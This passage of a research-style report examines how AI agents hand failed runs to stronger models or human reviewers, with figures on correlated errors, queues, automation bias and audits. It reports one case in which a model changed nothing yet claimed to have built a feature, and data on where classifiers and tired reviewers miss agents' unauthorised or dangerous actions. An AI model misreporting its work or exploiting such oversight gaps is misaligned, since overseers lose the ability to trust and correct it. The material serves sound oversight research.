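b + ρ√(b(1 − b)(1 − a)/a).

This follows from a formula for shared errors in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). In the claims example, the agent's model is wrong on 10% of coverage checks and the stronger model on 5%. Chen measured an average correlation of 0.46 on the mixed benchmarks. At that correlation, the stronger model would be wrong on 35% of the claims that the agent's model gets wrong, so q would be 65% instead of 95%.

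Choosing a fallback from another provider helps a little. In Chen's data, the correlation was 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. For the claims agent, the lower correlation would raise q on the failures from 60% to 65%.

Gorbett and colleagues found an even smaller benefit when two models judged whether statements were true. They used probes to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A less accurate partner can cancel the benefit of a lower correlation, because shared errors also depend on each model's accuracy. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it makes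 more sense to test a specific pair than to rely on the models being from different families.

Pairwise correlations are not enough to predict how often more than two models will all fail on the same problem. In Chen's largest test, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, but a standard calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. That 5.2% was only 17 problems, so the exact gap is uncertain.

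A second model can also agree with the first because both made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An agent that treats a second model's agreement as proof will miss many of these shared errors.

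### What the fallback should receive

The fallback can restart from the original task, continue from the unfinished state, or continue from both that state and the first model's reasoning. Son and colleagues chose a restart so that a weak model's reasoning would not mislead the strong one, a problem that seemed to occur in Ganz and colleagues' handoffs.

Unfinished work can mislead a model even without any reasoning attached. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, collected 198 cases where an agent had submitted its work as complete but hidden tests still failed. They gave five other models the original request and the resulting files or machine, without mentioning that an earlier attempt had failed. On the coding projects, which came from a benchmark called DeepSWE, every model did much worse than when it started from scratch:

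| Model | From scratch | From the inherited work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

In the median case, the inherited work already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, but the models tended to accept it as it was. In 59% to 88% of the failed continuations, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start, although the same models passed most of those tests when they started from scratch. In one case, Gemini inspected the inherited code, ran the visible tests, changed nothing and reported that it had built the requested feature.

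The ranking of the models also changed. GLM beat Qwen by 18 points when starting from scratch but trailed it by 15 when continuing inherited work, so a developer should test fallback models on the kind of start they will have in use.

Unlike in this test, the system in a routed handover can warn the fallback that a monitor has flagged the run. Wang and colleagues' restarts came with such a warning, and there the old edits helped. The warning may explain much of the difference, but neither study tested the same work with and without one. Knowing about a fault also isn't always enough to fix it. In 11 of 30 failed continuations that Li and colleagues examined, GPT-6-Sol identified a fault in the inherited work and tried to repair it, but still failed.

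#### The case for continuing

Continuing from where the first model stopped saves the fallback from repeating useful work. In one of Lei and Huang's runs, the agent had to put a clean ladle on a dining table. The cheap model found the ladle, then repeatedly put it down and picked it up without washing it. The strong model took over after nine actions and finished in six more. Continuing can also create extra work. *Handoff Debt* (2026) defines a measure of the extra effort a new agent spends working out what the old one did when the handover leaves that out.

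Lei and Huang also compared restarting with continuing on 274 household tasks. Their version of SWE-Router solved 115 when the strong model restarted the task. When the strong model continued from the current state, the system solved 106 with the same threshold for switching and 147 with a new threshold chosen for continuing. Continuing with the new threshold cost about 3% more than restarting. A fair comparison therefore needs a separate threshold for each method.

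Continuing a run can succeed where a restart would probably fail. The strong model took over after 16 actions on 65 tasks that each model had failed when working alone from the start, and it solved 12 of them. Some of these successes may have been luck, since the strong model's results varied between attempts at the same task.

The apparent contradiction between these household results and the coding results may arise partly because mistakes are easier to find and fix in ALFWorld. The current state there is a room with objects in it, and a misplaced ladle is easy to see and move. A half-finished program can contain a wrong assumption that affects several files and that the visible tests don't catch.

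#### Passing on facts without the reasoning

Lei and Huang's strong model received the task, the current state, the permitted actions and a short record of past actions and their results, but not the cheap model's private reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning seems a sensible default, but *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) notes that this can also delete intermediate results and checks that appear nowhere else. A summary is one alternative, but it can repeat the old mistakes, as in Wang and colleagues' restarts.

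The handover needs to be more formal when irreversible actions restrict restarting. The system in *Do Not Restart* first lists what is settled and what remains to be done, based on the request, the record so far and receipts from the tools. In the earlier invoice example, only the receipt remains to be done. The stronger model then proposes all the remaining actions at once. A program rejects the plan if it repeats the payment or leaves out the receipt, and counts an action as done only when the tool confirms it.

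Across five test environments, this system completed 70.8% of tasks with GPT-5.4-mini handing over to GPT-5.5. Using GPT-5.5 throughout completed 69.6% and cost about three times as much. The list is the weak point, because the program can't detect that a plan omits something if the list omits it too. An audit found that the list included 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the tasks still required.

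## What human reviewers can absorb

A stronger model can take over many runs at once, but a person can review only one case at a time. The reviewer's price, c, and success rate, q, therefore depend on how much work the agents send, although both are fixed in the cost rule.

Suppose a firm runs 1,000 tasks a day with 20 steps each, and its agents ask a person about 2% of the steps. That makes 400 requests, or 33 hours of work at five minutes each. Five reviewers who each work eight hours would be busy 83% of the time. If the agents asked about 2.4% of steps instead, the requests would fill all 40 hours. Switching models could easily raise the rate by more than that, since DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models' default thresholds differ widely.

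### The cost of waiting

Requests arrive unevenly, so a queue forms well before the reviewers are busy all the time. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average. If a single reviewer is busy for a share u of the time, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average review time.

| Share of time busy | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, five reviewers sharing a queue |
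|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 review time | 0.05 review times |
| 80% | 4 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 19 | 3.5 |

Sharing a queue makes the waits much shorter, but they still grow about sixfold between 80% and 95%.

Each request also delays the ones behind it. With one reviewer who is busy a fraction u of the time, this added delay totals u/(1 − u)² review times. When the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, an extra request waits for four review times and adds 20 to the total wait of the others. At 95%, it waits for 19 and adds 380.

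The cost of this delay should be included in c. Suppose each minute that a claim waits costs the firm two cents, and the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. An extra five-minute review then adds 120 minutes of waiting, or $2.40, which raises c for a coverage question from $12 to $14.40. The threshold falls from 0.91 to just under 0.90, so the agent with p = 0.90 should now carry on. If the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, the delay costs about $40 and the threshold falls to 0.71. Whether an agent should ask about a claim therefore depends on how often the other agents ask.

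### A threshold that follows the queue

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) builds this dependence into the routing rule. Social platforms have far more posts than people can check. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023. An AI immediately keeps or removes each post, and can also queue it for a person, who may reverse the decision.

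Platforms typically send a post to a person if its estimated harm falls between two fixed cut-offs. Lykouris and Weng point out that the harm of a borderline post may be quite predictable, and that a usually harmless type of post may include a few very harmful ones that only a person would recognise. They add that fixed cut-offs don't adjust for a sudden rise in posts or a shortage of reviewers.

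Their rule, BACID, estimates the harm that the AI's decision would be expected to cause over the post's lifetime if nobody reviewed it. It sends the post to a person when

weight × expected harm ≥ number of similar posts already waiting.

With a weight of 0.1, a post with an expected harm of 50 joins the queue if at most five similar posts are waiting, while a post with an expected harm of 10 joins only if at most one is. As the queue grows, new posts are added only if reviewers can prevent more harm by checking them.

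Lykouris and Weng compare each policy with an idealised one that has the same review capacity. If posts stay relevant 100 times as long, the extra loss from using only the AI, or from sending everything to people, can grow about 100-fold. The upper bound they prove on BACID's extra loss grows only tenfold. In simulations, BACID also did substantially better than rules that ignore the review queue.

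Reviewers' decisions also provide training data for the AI, which learns nothing from posts that nobody reviews. A second version of the method therefore sends some posts to reviewers because labeling them would help train the AI. It allows only one such post in the queue at a time, so that collecting data doesn't use up the reviewers' time.

Both versions assume that a reviewer always sees a post's true harm. A moderator can still remove a post after it goes online, but a late review may be useless to an agent that has to wait for an answer.

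### When to ask for a diagnosis

In *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity*, Zhou, Zhang and Peng (2026) study an expert who diagnoses a failed run and leaves the repair to the agent. The system saves the agent's work at a checkpoint after each stage. Restarting from checkpoint 1 keeps the first stage and redoes the rest, so it can remove only errors made after the first stage. The agent therefore needs the location of the earliest error.

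The system keeps a probability for each possible location. When new evidence arrives, it multiplies each probability by how likely that evidence would be if the error were there, then rescales them to add up to 100%. In one example with three stages, a test fails 80% of the time if the earliest error is in stage 3 but only 20% of the time if it is in stage 1:

| Earliest error | Before the test | After the test fails | After the expert points to stage 2 |
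|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 7% | 1% |
| Stage 1 | 30% | 16% | 5% |
| Stage 2 | 25% | 34% | 74% |
| Stage 3 | 20% | 43% | 20% |

After the failed test, returning to checkpoint 2 has a 50% chance of keeping the error. The expert's report raises this to 79% and lowers the chance for checkpoint 1 from 16% to 5%. The report is valuable because it changes which work the agent should keep. Even a perfect report would be useless if the agent would rebuild everything regardless of where the error was.

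#### Repair first or ask first

The agent can also try a repair before asking a person. Zhou and colleagues analyse this choice in a simplified model where an expert always finds the error and a repair works whenever it starts from a checkpoint before the error.

In one example, the error has a 25% chance of being in stage 1, 25% in stage 2 and 50% in stage 3. Repairing costs 2 from checkpoint 0, 1 from checkpoint 1 and nothing from checkpoint 2. A diagnosis costs 0.2, and a run that finishes on time earns 10.

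| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ask, then repair | 0.95 |
| Repair from checkpoint 2, and ask if that fails | 0.85 |
| Repair from checkpoint 2, and rebuild everything if that fails | 1.00 |

The second plan is the cheapest, but it needs an expert to be free after the first repair fails. Suppose another run also needs a diagnosis then. A diagnosis would save that run 1.05 but the first run only 0.30, so if there is only one expert, they should help the other run. The first run would then have to rebuild, so asking at the start is the better plan for it. With two experts, the first run can safely try a repair before asking. Adding the second expert reduces the expected number of diagnoses from 2 to 1.5.

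Adding experts can also increase demand for their help. In one example, three runs need help at the start and two more need it later. A single expert is busy from the beginning, so the first run tries a repair on its own. With two experts, that run asks for help before trying a repair, and total diagnoses rise from three to five. Net value (earnings minus operating costs) improves in both examples.

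A larger pool of experts can also justify riskier repairs. Zhou and colleagues prove that adding experts never makes it better to keep less work in the first repair, provided a full rebuild is the best option without help if that repair fails. In another example, a second expert moved the best starting point from checkpoint 1, with an 86% chance of immediate success, to checkpoint 3, with a 50% chance. The cheaper repair saved 0.49 on average but added 0.35 in diagnosis costs. These figures exclude the extra expert's salary.

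#### Simulations and a replay

Zhou and colleagues then built a controller, DRRC, that looks a few repairs ahead and takes expected waiting times into account. They simulated groups of 180 runs with two experts who named the right stage 78% of the time. Load is the time needed to diagnose every run once, as a share of the experts' available time. The last row shows the version of DRRC that predicts repair success and diagnosis time for each task:

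| Policy | Net value per run, 50% load | Net value per run, 125% load | Finished on time, 125% load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.543 | 0.543 | 87.6% |
| Ask at every failure | 0.554 | 0.181 | 37.2% |
| Ask selectively | 0.611 | 0.590 | 88.5% |

Asking at every failure was slightly better than never asking when the experts had plenty of time, but much worse when they didn't. Reordering the queue recovered only part of the loss, raising net value to at most 0.365. Selective asking helped mainly by reducing the resources spent on repairs, since it hardly changed how many runs finished.

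When the researchers increased the pool from one expert to three at a fixed arrival rate, the share of runs in which the agent asked an expert before the first repair rose from 44% to 89%, and expert time per run doubled. A firm that plans staffing from past requests could badly misjudge demand, because those requests depended on how many experts it had at the time.

The experts also have to be as accurate as the controller assumes. When they named the right stage only 55% of the time but the controller still assumed 78%, it did worse than if it had never asked them.

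Zhou and colleagues replayed recorded repairs of 177 software defects from 11 code repositories, with a simulated queue for two experts. Compared with never asking an expert, DRRC raised the share of tasks finished on time by 3.27 percentage points and net value by 1.85%, or 0.011 per task. The 95% interval for the gain per task was −0.057 to 0.035, so the true effect could be a loss.

In the replay, a model with access to the correct repairs wrote the "expert" reports, and no person took part. The reports were probably better than a hurried reviewer's advice. Across 885 pairs of defect and repair model, they turned 153 failures into successes but also 56 successes into failures. The replay had only one checkpoint, so it couldn't test the choice of where to restart.

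### How many errors reviewers catch

The reviewer in the claims example is right 97% of the time when the agent is right 90% of the time. If this reviewer checks the agent's answers and never overturns a right one, they must catch 70% of its errors. Reviewing is then worthwhile when

(1 − p) × share of errors caught > c/L.

If a review costs $12, an error costs $200, and 10% of the cases sent for review contain an error, review saves money only when the reviewer catches more than 60% of the errors. A reviewer who caught half would prevent an average of $10 in losses per review, so the firm would save money by not asking.

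People often follow a machine's advice too readily, which is called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where a person accepts wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem that the machine didn't flag. When an agent routes requests to reviewers, they may approve a bad request and overlook a problem in an earlier step that the agent classified as safe.

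Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings dropped from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. CoDoC's calculation, by contrast, was based on the assumption that clinicians would read the cases passed to them as well as they did in routine work.

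The size of the bias depends on the people and the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people abandoned their own answer for an AI's wrong one. The rate was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A reviewer with a long queue has an obvious reason to avoid that work.

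#### Attention over many reviews

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on the code fell by 22%. The reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half, which may reflect a growing backlog.

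Yu and colleagues think reviewers became less careful, but the agents' code may also have improved, and the data contain no direct measure of its quality. Approval of the agents' code rose with a reviewer's experience and not with the calendar date, which is some evidence that better code isn't the explanation. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories didn't rise, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

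Tests with planted errors can measure attention directly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

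This is a company's study of its own product. The testers also weren't working on projects they cared about, so real users might be more careful. But if a reviewer caught 13.6% of the claims agent's errors, each $12 review would prevent only $2.72 of expected loss.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which may be because they pay more attention to a few important questions than to many small ones, or simply because they prefer another approach.

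Users seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) summarises an Anthropic study in which new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%, perhaps because they watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. Part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing a default setting they dislike, according to the study's text as reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

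A firm can measure its reviewers' catch rate by adding a few known errors to the queue. The measured rate is probably too high, as it is with errors planted in a pipeline, a problem *Counting the Bandages* (2026) also notes. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely less on an AI when they have to give their own answer before seeing its recommendation. Answering first takes longer, though, and lengthens the queue.

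### Triggers that don't use confidence

A firm can also set fixed triggers in advance for sending cases to a person. These can help catch errors that the agent makes with full confidence, which a threshold on predicted failure misses because it sends only the cases predicted to fail.

#### Approval before irreversible actions

Requiring approval for irreversible actions has a person check the steps where an error would do the most harm. But if each of the 1,000 daily tasks ends in a payment, reviewing them all takes 83 hours, two and a half times as long as reviewing the 400 requests based on predicted failure. Most of the payments will be fine, which makes it hard for reviewers to stay attentive.

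The reviewer may also see too little to catch a mistake. A payout based on a misread date looks reasonable unless the reviewer opens the original form. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim, it makes no payment, so no reviewer gets an approval request.

It helps to keep the list of actions that people must review short. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files freely and edit files inside the project, where version control makes changes easy to review. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as running most commands, and blocks those that look dangerous. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks a person.

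The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent went beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

#### Random audits

In an audit, reviewers check a random sample of the steps that nobody flagged, so it rarely prevents a particular error. If they check 50 of 19,600 unflagged steps a day, a one-off mistake has about a 0.3% chance of being in the sample.

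Audits are much better at finding recurring errors than one-off errors. Suppose the agent confidently misreads one clause, and this affects 1% of the unflagged steps. At fifty audits a day, there would be a 92% chance of including at least one such step within five days. The firm could then correct all the affected claims.

Audits also show whether it is safe to leave a type of step unreviewed. *Counting the Bandages* recommends about 3/e audits without an error, where e is the highest acceptable error rate. A limit of 1% requires 300 clean audits, which would take 25 hours. The rule holds only if auditors notice every error. If they notice only 70%, 300 clean audits show only that the error rate is below about 1.4%.

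#### Staged oversight

A firm can start with full review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from a mistake.

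By the rule for audits, if 100 patients are checked and no errors are found, the error rate could still be 3%. With 500 patients, it could still be 0.6%. The first stage can therefore reveal common faults but not rare ones. The weekly sample can pick up problems that begin later, for example after a change of model, though this may take a while.

Utah's earlier pilot, for repeat prescriptions, relies more on the AI to escalate cases to a person. People oversee the first refills, and the AI eventually works alone except on cases it escalates, according to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026). Escalation alone would miss a refill that the AI wrongly classifies as safe. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the possible harm by excluding new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes to treatment.

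### Combining the triggers

Each trigger leaves a different gap. The review times are for the firm with 1,000 tasks a day:

| Trigger | Confident errors it can find | What it misses | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure, 2% of steps | None above the threshold | Errors that the agent considers safe | 33 hours |
| Approval of every payment | Those visible when the agent pays | Wrong refusals and plausible payouts | 83 hours |
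| 50 random audits | Mainly those that recur | Most one-off errors | 4 hours |
| Staged oversight | Common ones, early on | Rare errors and many later ones | High at first, then low |

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates combining AI flags with staff review in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. In one version, staff review only the cases that the AI flags. In the other, they also carry out ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases. Even when the AI found every error it was capable of detecting, only 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors using flags alone, compared with 27 using both. The AI could not detect some kinds of error at all.

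The quality of human review mattered about as much as the quality of the flags. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors shown to them instead of 100%, the number of jurisdictions that met the target fell from 21 to 17 with flags alone and from 27 to 24 with both.

For the firm with five reviewers, adding 50 audits a day to the 400 requests would raise the share of time reviewers are busy from 83% to 94%. If audits and requests shared one queue, waits would increase sharply. Reviewers can instead answer requests first and do audits when no requests are waiting, since an audit can be delayed but an agent that has asked for help usually can't continue without an answer.
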